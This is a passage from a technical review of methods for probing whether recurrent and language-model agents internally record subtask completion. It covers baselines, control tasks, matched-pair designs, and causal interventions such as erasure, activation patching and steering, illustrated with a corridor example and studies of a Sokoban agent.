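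Most studies train one probe for all time steps, but *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) trained a separate small network for each step to recover an instruction from the agent's memory. Applied to completion flags, this design would prevent a probe from using elapsed time to predict completion, because all its examples would come from the same time step. However, each probe may rely on different activations, so together they would not show that the agent keeps one stable record of completion.

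### Where to read

The hidden state is the natural place to look for progress in a recurrent agent, but many recurrent agents have more than one layer, and the choice of layer can affect the result. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), a linear probe read the position of one maze agent from its last recurrent layer with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for a simpler agent. The lower figure doesn't prove that the first agent had less information about its position, because its other layers may have held more.

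A transformer produces activations for every token (such as a word, image patch or action) at every layer. *Emergent temporal abstractions* probed each layer of a six-layer transformer trained to predict the moves of agents that visit coloured cells in a set order. The input did not name the current subgoal, but a linear probe's accuracy at identifying it jumped from 30% to about 50% near the middle of the network. In networks trained for a long time, accuracy fell again in the layers near the output, plausibly because those layers specialise in predicting the next move. Researchers who probe every layer should choose the best one on validation episodes and score it on separate episodes, since chance would otherwise inflate the reported maximum.

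The best layer to probe also depends on what the label requires. Bhardwaj and colleagues could read normalised time from the first layer of a robot-arm policy's language network, but needed a middle layer for a probe that responded to the instruction.

The probe takes as input the average of the activations over all tokens at a layer. Averaging keeps the input the same size for any number of tokens, and it works well if many tokens carry the signal. But if only one token in 500 carries a completion flag, averaging shrinks the flag's contribution to 1/500 of its original size and mixes it with variation from the other tokens. A probe on the last token avoids this problem if the network has gathered the relevant information there.

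If a model writes out its reasoning, the choice of position also includes whether to probe before or after that text. In the grid study, activations from after the reasoning best predicted the next action, but those from before it were better at predicting sequences of five to seven actions. A progress probe that works only after the reasoning may be reading a statement the model has just written, such as "I have the key", rather than a record carried from earlier steps.

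A probe can also get the answer from inputs other than the hidden state. Janny and colleagues reduced their position error from 0.77 to 0.44 metres by giving the probe the goal and the action just before the predicted moment. This is a legitimate way to study what the agent knows about its own motion, but the improvement cannot be attributed to information in the hidden state.

### Scores and switch delay

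For continuous labels, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² / Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average label. It can be negative on new data, which means that the probe did worse than a constant guess. The mean absolute error is easier to interpret because it has the same unit as the label. For normalised time, always guessing 0.5 already gives an average error of about 0.25, so an error of 0.2 is poor even though it may sound small.

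Plain accuracy is misleading for completion flags. If the agent has the key in only 10% of steps, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the probe's accuracy on "yes" steps and its accuracy on "no" steps, so this probe scores 50%. Another option is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random "yes" step a higher score than a random "no" step.

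All of these scores can be high for a probe that follows elapsed time, because completed subtasks come late in an episode. Switch delay is harder to satisfy. Let t* be the step at which the simulator registers completion, and t̂ the step at which the probe's probability rises above 0.5 and stays there for a few steps. The delay is

D = t̂ − t*

Suppose agents pick up the key at steps 20, 40 and 60 in three episodes, and a probe that has learned only elapsed time switches at step 40 in each. The delays are +20, 0 and −20, which average 0 even though the probe does not detect the pick-up. Researchers should therefore also report the spread of the delays and the episodes in which the probe never switches or switches without a completion. A consistent delay of −2 would suggest that the probe responds to the approach, perhaps to the key filling the view, rather than to the pick-up.

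*Emergent temporal abstractions* comes close to measuring how quickly a network registers a completed subgoal. It plots single episodes in which a learned switch turns on almost exactly when the subgoal changes. But the module containing the switch had access to whole episodes during training, including later steps, so the plots don't establish how quickly the original network registers the completion.

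### Averaged curves and the moment of completion

Papers often plot the probe's output averaged over many episodes, as a line that rises smoothly from start to finish. In the three episodes above, the true flag jumps from 0 to 1 at steps 20, 40 and 60, one in each episode, so its average jumps to 1/3, then 2/3, then 1. With hundreds of episodes, these jumps blend into a smooth rise. A probe that tracks elapsed time and never jumps could produce the same line.

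Neuroscientists have long argued over whether a signal that rises gradually on average also ramps up in single trials or jumps in a step. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* examined a signal in animals' brains whose average rises before a movement. When the researchers fitted single trials, about half looked more like ramps and half more like steps, although other evidence led them to favour ramps. Single episodes from an artificial agent may also be too noisy to show which pattern its activations follow.

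It helps to align episodes on the event of interest before averaging. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* did this with the estimated moment an animal commits to a choice, and found that some neurons ramp up to that moment while others step. Researchers who study agents don't have to estimate when a subtask is complete, because the simulator records it exactly.

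They should use that record to align episodes, not the moment when the probe's output crosses a threshold. *Tamping Ramping* shows how the latter can mislead. In 1,000 simulated trials, a dopamine signal driven purely by noise seemed to ramp up before each decision when the researchers aligned the trials on decision time. High values of the signal made a decision more likely, and values close together in time were similar, so the average rose beforehand. The same could happen before a pick-up if random changes in an agent's activations make the agent more likely to reach for the key. The change across the moment of completion is therefore more informative than the rise before it.

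When the agent completes a subtask, the completion flag goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, while elapsed time increases by only one and the agent hardly moves. A probe that tracks time or position should therefore barely change at that step. This test requires a training label that can jump. A probe trained on normalised time learns to rise evenly, so a smooth output from it does not show that the agent has no completion flag.

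Sudden changes in an agent's value estimate can be similarly informative. Janny and colleagues describe a robot whose way was blocked by people. Its value estimate fell as it tried a detour, then jumped when it gave up that route, even though the robot was no closer to the goal. Elapsed time cannot explain that jump. However, this is a single episode, which the researchers interpreted afterwards.

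The output can also jump at completion just because the agent sees the key disappear from the floor as it is picked up. If the output tracks completion, it should stay high after the agent turns away and can no longer see where the key lay.

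## Controls that rule out shortcuts

A probe that correctly predicts subtask completion on new episodes may be using the agent's internal record of completion, or it may be using the camera view, the step number or the agent's last move. It may also have learned the task itself from its training labels. Researchers test most of these alternatives by training a second predictor on only the suspected shortcut. If the second predictor does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the agent tracks progress.

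### A corridor with pauses

The corridor task shows how well such predictors can do. Suppose an experimenter holds the agent at its starting position, cell 5, for p steps, where p is a whole number from 0 to 10, each equally likely. The agent then takes the fastest route, so it touches the switch at t = 5 + p and reaches the goal at t = 15 + p. One run for each value of p gives 231 moments, including the first and last of every run. By 121 of those moments, the agent had already touched the switch.

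The table shows how often the best possible predictor that reads no activations is right about whether the agent has touched the switch. The start and any step on which the experimenter holds the agent in place count as the action "stay".

| Information used | Correct out of 231 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "touched") | 121 | 52% |
| Cell | 176 | 76% |
| Step number | 201 | 87% |
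| Step number and cell | 206 | 89% |
| Last action | 220 | 95% |
| Last action and cell | 231 | 100% |

A probe with 95% accuracy on these runs might therefore be reading only the last action.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A flexible probe can do well by memorising its training data. One common check is to shuffle the labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly permuted the training labels, left the activations and test labels unchanged, and retrained the probe. The retrained probe should score at chance. If it doesn't, the original score may partly come from the balance of the labels or the way the probe was fitted.

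Fully shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new episodes, so they can't show how easily a probe exploits one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this with a random task that a probe can learn. Their real task was to predict the part of speech of each word from a language model's activations. In the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as

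selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was far better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

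A control task for a navigation agent has to attach its random labels to something that appears in both the training and test episodes. If every location in a building gets a random label and the test episodes take place in other buildings, no probe can beat chance on the control task, so every probe will seem selective. Object categories and step numbers are better choices because they recur across buildings.

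Selectivity also has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may have little in common with the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a random task must come from the probe alone. If an agent's activations clearly identify every object in view, a probe can easily learn random labels for those objects, and its success partly reflects what the agent represents. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, and argues that this doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

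### Untrained networks

A network's design may be enough to make a quantity decodable before any training. Hewitt and Liang compared a trained language model with an untrained recurrent network that received the same word representations. Linear probes were almost equally accurate on the two, reaching 96.6% on the second layer of the trained model and 96.3% on the untrained network. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for the trained model and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

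The control for a navigation agent is a copy of the same network with fresh random weights. Because an untrained agent cannot navigate on its own, researchers feed it the observations and actions from the trained agent's episodes, or make both agents follow the same forced routes, as Dwivedi and colleagues did. An untrained recurrent network still mixes every input into its hidden state, which can retain traces of recent views and moves for a while. If a probe detects subtask completion equally well in both networks, the probe's score does not show that the agent learned to record completion.

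*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why linear probes can do so well on untrained networks. A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features of an input can approximate almost any smooth function of that input. In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 features, matching its accuracy on a trained network.

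The difference was larger in real image models, though it depended on the probe's settings. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with people and animals and trained linear probes to recover their positions from DINOv3, a pretrained image model. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy. But these probes all used the same penalty on large weights, which put the untrained network at a disadvantage. It reached 0.66 with a tuned penalty. Researchers should tune the probe separately for the untrained network and repeat the test with several sets of random weights.

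The paper also proposes tests of the representation itself. One of them, reverse predictivity, predicts the activations h from the quantity z:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here E is the average over examples, and W and μ are fitted. The result is the share of the activations' variance explained by a linear function of z. In the simulation, with 1,024 features, this share was about 0.99 for a network trained with a strong weight penalty and 0.2 for a random network, although probes recovered the coordinates from both. DINOv3 scored only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for its untrained copy. A related test checks whether z lies along the directions in which the activations vary most.

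Low scores on these tests would be weak evidence against a completion flag. An agent's hidden state also has to represent walls, furniture and its own motion, so one yes/no fact should account for little of its variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests give too little weight to quantities stored along low-variance directions. Their third test, transfer to changed conditions, is more useful for studying progress.

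### The current view and location

An observation-only baseline predicts completion from the current camera image, without access to the agent's memory. In the corridor, where the observation is the cell number, this baseline is right 76% of the time. The agent enters cells 0 and 6 to 10 only after reaching the switch, so the baseline can predict completion correctly there. In cells 1 to 4 it is right half the time. In cell 5 its best guess is "not touched", because the agent spends more time there before touching the switch than after.

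The image baseline needs a capable predictor, because a linear probe on raw pixels could miss a visible key. The researcher would then attribute to the agent's memory information that was in the image. A fairer baseline takes the output of the agent's own vision network, before the recurrent layer, and uses a probe at least as flexible as the one on the hidden state. Adding the last few images shows whether short-term visual memory would be enough to make the same predictions.

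Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, used such a baseline with video-language models, which answer questions about footage. They probed the models' activations for whether the footage so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question, a label much like a completion flag. On one set of short clips, a probe on raw image features had an AUROC of 0.654, where 0.5 is chance, and a probe on the model's activations reached 0.874. On other sets, the raw features scored at or near chance. How well raw observations predict the label therefore varies with the data, so researchers have to measure it on their own episodes.

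Location needs a separate baseline, since a recurrent agent may keep track of where it is even when the image doesn't show it. Within one building, the baseline can use simulator coordinates. These mean little in another building, so for new buildings the baseline can use distance from the start, distance to the goal and room type.

### Elapsed time

The best time-only predictor looks up, for each step number, whether most of the runs still in progress have touched the switch. At t = 4, none of the 11 runs has. One has at t = 5, two at t = 6, and so on until all have at t = 15. From t = 5 to t = 14, the predictor is wrong about 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 runs, which makes 30 errors. It is never wrong before or after that, so its accuracy is

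1 − 30/231 = 87%

The random pauses make time much less informative in the middle of the episode. At t = 10, six of the 11 runs have touched the switch, so the best guess from time alone is right only 55% of the time. Overall accuracy stays high because most other time steps are easy to guess. Balanced accuracy is also 87%, and the AUROC is 0.95. Reporting scores separately for each time step is therefore better. At t = 10, a probe that reads a completion record should be right nearly every time.

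A shuffled-label control does not detect a probe that relies only on the step number. If the experimenter shuffles the labels over all 231 moments, a retrained probe should score about 52%. A probe that reads only the step number scores 87% on the real labels, which gives it a selectivity of 35 points. This gap could come from the labels' link to time or their link to the switch, because shuffling breaks both. It would therefore be wrong here to follow Barez and colleagues in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

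Shuffling labels only among moments with the same step number controls for elapsed time. At t = 10, six runs still have the label "touched" and five "not touched", but the labels are assigned to runs at random. A probe that reads only a clock now scores 87% on both the real and control labels, so its advantage falls to zero. A probe that reads a perfect completion record still has an advantage of 13 points.

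*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies this method to language models. The researchers copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning, and trained a probe to predict whether the copy would produce the right answer. Copies from early positions in the text worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.836 on the real labels and 0.552 on labels shuffled within each position. It was 0.615 in a second control that gave every position one fixed random label, so the activations contained some information about position.

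Researchers should still train a predictor on the step number itself, because a control probe may decode the step number from the activations imperfectly. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) did this with language-model agents that carry out household tasks in text. They deleted an earlier exchange containing the agent's plan, measured how much the agent's activations changed, and tried to predict the size of this change at later steps. On new tasks, a predictor using the step number and its square had an R² of 0.575, and a probe on the activations had 0.847. After they removed what the step number could predict, the activations explained about 57% of the remaining variance. Mehta and Datta call the result exploratory because they chose the layer using the full dataset. A separate estimate for each step number would have been a stricter baseline than a quadratic curve.

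Choosing different examples can sometimes make elapsed time a weaker predictor. Ben-Ami and colleagues first took their "not yet" examples only from before the evidence appeared in the video, and time alone had an AUROC of 0.950. When they added examples from after the evidence had left the 16-second window, that AUROC fell to 0.527. Probes on the activations of seven models still scored between 0.733 and 0.905 under their strictest sampling. This is harder to do with subtask completion, because completed subtasks usually stay completed. Researchers can get late "not done" examples only by delaying a subtask, making it fail or undoing it.

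### The last action and the visible text

In the corridor runs, the agent moves right only after it has touched the switch, so the last action alone predicts whether it has touched the switch with 95% accuracy. A baseline should include the last several actions, because a recurrent agent can also store whether it has recently turned around or picked something up.

For agents built on language models, the input text is another shortcut because it may state that a subtask is done. A simple baseline to check for this uses TF-IDF, which counts words or letter sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that runs with similar activations varied less in their number of steps (correlation −0.35). But the similarity of the text the agents had read predicted this variation better (−0.63), and the activations added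 little after controlling for the full text.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared activations with a wide range of such baselines in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*. They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs of language-model agents. A language model labelled the moments when an agent should compress its history, and those when it needed to recall information no longer in its context. The probes predicted these labels from the activations just before the agent's next action, on questions held out from training. The table gives average AUROCs.

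| Information used | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Context length and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Last tool used | 0.562 | 0.527 |
| Last action | 0.583 | 0.535 |
| Length, turns and tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| TF-IDF of recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Embedding of recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Activations, linear probe | 0.831 | 0.765 |

The evidence is stronger for recall, where the activations beat the best baseline by 0.155. For compression, a baseline using length, turns and tool already reaches 0.758, and the activations improve on it by 0.073. This gain is not much larger than the variation across the five data splits, which had a standard deviation of 0.036 for the activations and 0.056 for the baseline.

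The text baselines were also at a disadvantage because they received only the task description and the two latest exchanges, while the model received the full history. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the same short history, its activations scored 0.776 for compression and 0.761 for recall. The activations therefore still beat recent text on both labels, but for compression they were barely better than length, turns and tool. A language model computes its activations from the text, so even a large advantage over text would show only that the activations make the answer easier to extract, not that they contain something absent from the text. Wang and colleagues claim only that the activations predict these needs, and leave open whether the model uses the information.

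### The gain over all the baselines

Comparing the activations with each baseline separately does not show whether they add information to all the baselines combined, and neither does subtracting the best baseline's score from the probe's. Suppose the corridor agent's activations record only whether its pause lasted at most four steps. A probe on these activations can be right at most 56% of the time, which is 31 points worse than predicting from the step number alone. But predicting from both the step number and whether the pause was short can be right 94% of the time, so the activations do contain information that the step number lacks.

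Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline information to both probes. Let B be the baseline information, h the activations and S the score on new episodes. Then

gain = S([B; h]) − S([B; 0])

In the second term, zeros replace the activations. In the pause example, the gain is 94% − 87%, or about 7 points. For a navigator, B should contain the step number, features of the current view, the location, the last few actions and any visible text. Each step number needs its own entry so that even a linear probe can learn a separate guess for every step.

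Using this method, Hewitt and colleagues found that some information about parts of speech remained accessible much deeper in RoBERTa, a language model, than ordinary comparisons had suggested. Only the part already available from the individual words faded in the later layers.

They measure the gain in bits. Each probe assigns a probability to the correct label, and its average loss, H, is the mean of −log₂ of that probability. The gain is then

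H(y | B) − H(y | B, h)

At t = 10 in the corridor, the step number leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the switch, and a perfect completion record would remove all of it. At t = 4, there is no uncertainty to remove. Averaging the gain over whole episodes would therefore make even a perfect record look less informative than it is when the agent needs it.

Adding baselines can also make the test uninformative. In the corridor runs, the cell and the last action together predict completion perfectly, so the gain over the baselines is zero for any agent, even one that keeps a perfect record of completion. The researcher then needs episodes in which the cell and the last action don't fully predict completion.

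### Matched pairs

At t = 10, the agent that did not pause is back in cell 5 on its way to the goal. The agent that paused for ten steps is also in cell 5, about to make its first move. These two moments are a matched pair because place, view and elapsed time are the same, but only the first agent has touched the switch.

A natural score is the share of pairs in which the probe's output is higher for the moment with the completed subtask. Any predictor that uses only time and place gives both moments the same output, so it scores 50% if ties count as half. The 11 corridor runs contain 25 such pairs, spread over cells 1 to 5. Ben-Ami and colleagues keep both members of a pair together in either the training or the test data. Pairs that share a run are not independent evidence.

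This pair still differs in the last action. The agent without a pause has just moved right, while the experimenter has just held the other in place. Holding both agents for one more step removes the difference. At t = 11, both are in cell 5 and their last action is "stay", but one should now go right and the other left. If the agent's input lists the move it attempted instead of what happened, the experimenter also has to set that input to "stay".

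An extra pause does not erase the earlier moves from the agent's memory. The first agent has moved ten times and the second not at all. In every run with a pause, the agent has touched the switch if and only if it has made at least five moves, so no combination of starting pauses can distinguish a record of the switch from a count of moves.

### Detours, failures, undone subtasks and new orders

A detour can distinguish a probe that counts moves from one that reads a completion record. Suppose the experimenter makes an agent step right to cell 6 and back, walk left to cell 1, then return to cell 5 at t = 10 without touching the switch. From t = 7 to t = 10, this agent is in the same cell as the agent that went straight to the switch, with the same last action and the same number of moves. The probe that counts moves will have the same output for both agents, but the output of the probe that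 reads a completion record should differ.

The runs can match even more closely if one agent tries the switch but fails. Suppose a light visible only from cell 0 shows whether the switch has worked. Two agents make the same moves, but in one run the switch is jammed and the light stays off. From t = 6 onwards, the two runs have the same current view, elapsed time and action history, and differ only in one earlier observation. Without the light or some other visible sign, no agent could know that its attempt had failed. The experimenter may have to force the agent with the jammed switch to walk away, since a competent agent would try again.

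Making a second touch turn the switch off tests whether the agent represents that a subtask has been undone. In one run, the agent touches the switch at t = 5, steps back to cell 1 and touches it again at t = 7. In another, it waits for two steps at the start and touches the switch once, also at t = 7. In both runs the agent then moves right five times and reaches cell 5 at t = 12, but the switch is on only in the second run. A probe that detects whether the agent has ever visited the switch will output "yes" for both.

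With two subtasks, a change of order tests whether the activations record which one is done. Suppose that, at the same time and place, agent A has fetched only a key and agent B only a lamp. Let k be the output of a probe for the key and l the output of a probe for the lamp. Then

D = [k(A) − k(B)] − [l(A) − l(B)]

Perfect flags give D = (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2. A clock, or a count of completed subtasks, gives 0. Ben-Ami and colleagues built a similar test from two video windows and two questions, with each window containing the evidence for only one question. Time, motion and brightness must score 0.5 on this design. Probes on the activations scored 0.727 over 1,208 such sets, and changing only the question reversed the order of the probe's outputs in 66.1% of cases.

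A stricter version trains the probe on episodes in which the key comes first and tests it on episodes in which the lamp comes first. Kutluozen and colleagues ran a comparable transfer test between two drawing styles. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained image model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for an untrained copy. But R² across styles was as low as −58.8, because the activations had a different scale in each style. After the researchers rescaled the trained model's predictions using half of the new data, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

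A completion probe could fail in the same way. It could rank moments correctly in the new order while all its outputs fall on one side of the threshold. AUROC would reveal this because it depends only on the ranking. If the ranking is also wrong, the agent itself may no longer be tracking its progress in an order it never trained on, so researchers should also check whether it can still complete the task.

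## Testing whether the agent uses the signal

After all of these controls, a probe may still detect whether the corridor agent has touched the switch. But the agent may choose its moves based on something else, such as its last action. Researchers test this by changing the agent's activations and observing where it goes.

Suppose an experimenter has held an agent at cell 5 of the corridor for ten steps, so it has not touched the switch and still needs to go left. If an edit makes its hidden state record that the switch is done, the agent should turn towards cell 10 and fail the task. The opposite edit, made to the agent that set off at once, touched the switch and is now back in cell 5, should send it to cell 0, where it touches the switch again and then walks to cell 10. The experimenter must make this edit only once, because an agent whose record was erased at every step would never get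 past cell 1.

### Replacing units with their average

The simplest intervention, often called mean ablation, tests single units or groups of units. The researcher records each unit's activation over many episodes, then reruns the agent with the tested units fixed at their averages. If the agent does worse, its behaviour depends on how those units vary. Researchers have used this method on agents that navigate to coordinates.

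Ablation does not show what the units represent. Suppose one unit of the corridor agent is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards, and the agent goes right whenever the unit is above 0.5. Over the 11 runs with pauses of 0 to 10 steps, the unit's average is 121/231, or 0.52. With the unit fixed at 0.52, the agent walks straight to cell 10. Averaged over only the run with the longest pause, the value would be 11/26, or 0.42, and the agent would get stuck next to the switch. The unit never takes either value in a normal run. Either failure shows that the agent needs the unit, but fixing a unit that detects walls might also make the agent fail.

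### Erasing a decodable direction

Erasure targets information instead of units. If a linear probe reads the switch along the direction w, the researcher can remove that direction from the activations h:

h' = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The old probe now gives the same output at every step, but a new probe may still succeed. In an example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), one channel measures a signal s plus a distractor d, and another measures only d. The best probe subtracts the second channel from the first, so w = (1, −1). Removing this direction leaves s/2 + d in both channels, so both still contain part of the signal.

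Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the step on BERT, a language model that predicts words from context. They trained a linear probe on its last layer, removed the directions the probe used, trained another on what was left, and continued until a new probe did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. They erased six properties of words this way, some of them grammatical, and then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

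| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
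| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing this information did no harm. Erasing coarse part of speech did a great deal of harm, and the random control shows that the loss was not just due to having fewer dimensions. For grammatical relations, most of the damage may come from removing 738 directions, regardless of what they encode. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure, though six cases are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

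Erasure may also remove properties that are correlated with the target. In the corridor runs, erasing the switch would remove much of the information about which way the agent last moved. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the erased label back to the network as an extra input and retraining only the output layer. Accuracy recovered for five of the six properties but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so in that case erasure had removed other information too. A navigation researcher could run the same check with the completion flag.

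Later methods remove less. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest average change that leaves no linear relationship between the activations and the label. In the two-channel example, it changes only the first channel and leaves d in both. A variant uses the true label, which a simulator can supply at every step. For a completion flag f with average f̄, it becomes

h' = h − (μ₁ − μ₀)(f − f̄)

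where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with the flag on and off. The edit moves the two groups of activations until their averages coincide. SPLINCE, a newer method that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes, also preserves the linear relationship between the activations and a second label. A researcher might use it to erase completion while protecting location.

These methods guarantee only that linear probes fail. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a small neural network may still recover the label, and so might the agent's later layers.

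### Copying activations between matched moments

Erasure can show that an agent needs some information, while copying an activation from one run into another tests whether a particular value of that information leads to a particular action. This method is called activation patching, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", replacing that activation was enough to produce the change.

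For the corridor, the two runs can be the matched pair at t = 11, when both agents are in cell 5 but only A has touched the switch. The researcher copies A's hidden state into B and lets B continue. B should now go right. Copying B's hidden state into A should make A go left.

Copying the whole hidden state proves little, however. The hidden state is the agent's only memory, so if both agents see the same thing, B will necessarily choose as A would have. The result shows that the agent uses its memory, but the memory might contain a count of moves instead of a record of the switch. The researcher should therefore copy only the component that the probe reads:

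h'_B = h_B + ((w · h_A − w · h_B)/‖w‖²) w

The pair with the jammed switch is better still, because both agents have made the same moves.

Distributed alignment search finds the component without a probe. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The researcher first writes a simple program that might describe the network, with a variable such as "switch touched". The researcher then uses training to find a part of the activations that, when copied between runs, makes the network behave as the program predicts, and tests the result on new pairs of runs. But because this search selects for edits that change behaviour, it can find a direction that affects the output but hardly varies in normal runs, even when the test on new pairs succeeds.

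### Shifting the activation along the probe direction

Steering needs no second run. The researcher chooses the value that the probe should read and moves the activation z just far enough in the direction w:

z' = z + ((target − current)/‖w‖²) w

For example, a probe with w = (3, 4) and no constant term gives 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the activation z = (0.1, 0.05). To raise the output by 0.25 to a target of 0.75, the researcher divides 0.25 by ‖w‖² = 25 and adds (0.25/25) × (3, 4) = (0.03, 0.04) to z. The new activation, z' = (0.13, 0.09), gives 0.39 + 0.36 = 0.75.

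The formula gives the smallest change to z that produces that reading. The new reading follows from arithmetic, so only what the agent does next is evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this formula to test steerability. For a yes/no flag, the formula applies to the probe's weighted sum before σ turns it into a probability. Raising the probability of "switch touched" from 0.1 to 0.9 means raising that sum, including the constant term, from −2.2 to 2.2.

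Steering can also test values between the two in a matched pair. If an agent slows down as it nears the end of its task, raising its progress reading in small steps should slow it down gradually.

### Planned moves in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined probes and steering in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* to study an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player walks around an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned from reward alone over 250 million steps and had no separate model of the game for trying out moves. It had three recurrent layers and updated each three times before every move. Each layer kept 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

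The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plans square by square. They gave every square two labels based on what the agent did later in the same episode. One was the direction from which the agent next stepped onto the square, and the other was the direction in which it next pushed a box off the square. Each label could be up, down, left, right or never.

A linear probe then predicted each square's label from only the 32 numbers stored at that square. With five possible labels, the probe had 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others from a separate set of levels. Because "never" was by far the most common label for many boards, they scored each label separately and averaged the scores. The probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the numbers from the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so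 the information about a square was mostly stored at that square.

When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the agent at first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked its way in. A few updates later, it had switched to a longer route that worked. In the examples, the agent found another route when the researchers added a wall across its planned one, but it sometimes kept its old plan when they removed a wall to open a shortcut. These are selected examples from hand-built levels, so they suggest how the agent plans but don't show how often it plans this way.

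Measurements over many levels are consistent with this. Holding the agent still for five steps at the start gave it 15 more updates, and the decoded plans became steadily more accurate over those updates. In levels where the obvious first push blocked a corridor, the agent needed to wait longer when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without waiting, but needed to wait three steps to solve at least half of those with a corridor of length 14.

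To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector to the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Control edits used random vectors of similar length. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes.

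| Edit | Layer 1, probe / random | Layer 2, probe / random | Layer 3, probe / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 94.6% / 33.7% | 90.1% / 29.8% | 98.8% / 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% / 31.5% | 72.7% / 30.9% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly did more than random ones, although the evidence is weaker for boxes in the first layer. In the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan also changed with the behaviour. The edits worked less often without the "never" vectors, especially for the agent's own path, so part of the effect came from closing off the short route.

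In another set of 200 levels, the agent failed every time unless it had time to wait. Editing its plan let it solve levels of this kind without waiting. This is good evidence that the edits do more than disrupt the agent, since disruption would be unlikely to make it better at a puzzle.

The study shows that the agent represents and uses planned future moves, but it does not show that the agent keeps a record of finished subtasks. Once the agent has pushed a box off a square for the last time, the square's label becomes "never", which is also the label of a square that no box ever crosses. The labels therefore describe only what is still to come. The Sokoban agent also sees the whole board, including which boxes are already on targets, so unlike the corridor agent at cell 5, it can work out the rest of the task without remembering anything.

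### Why an edit may have no effect

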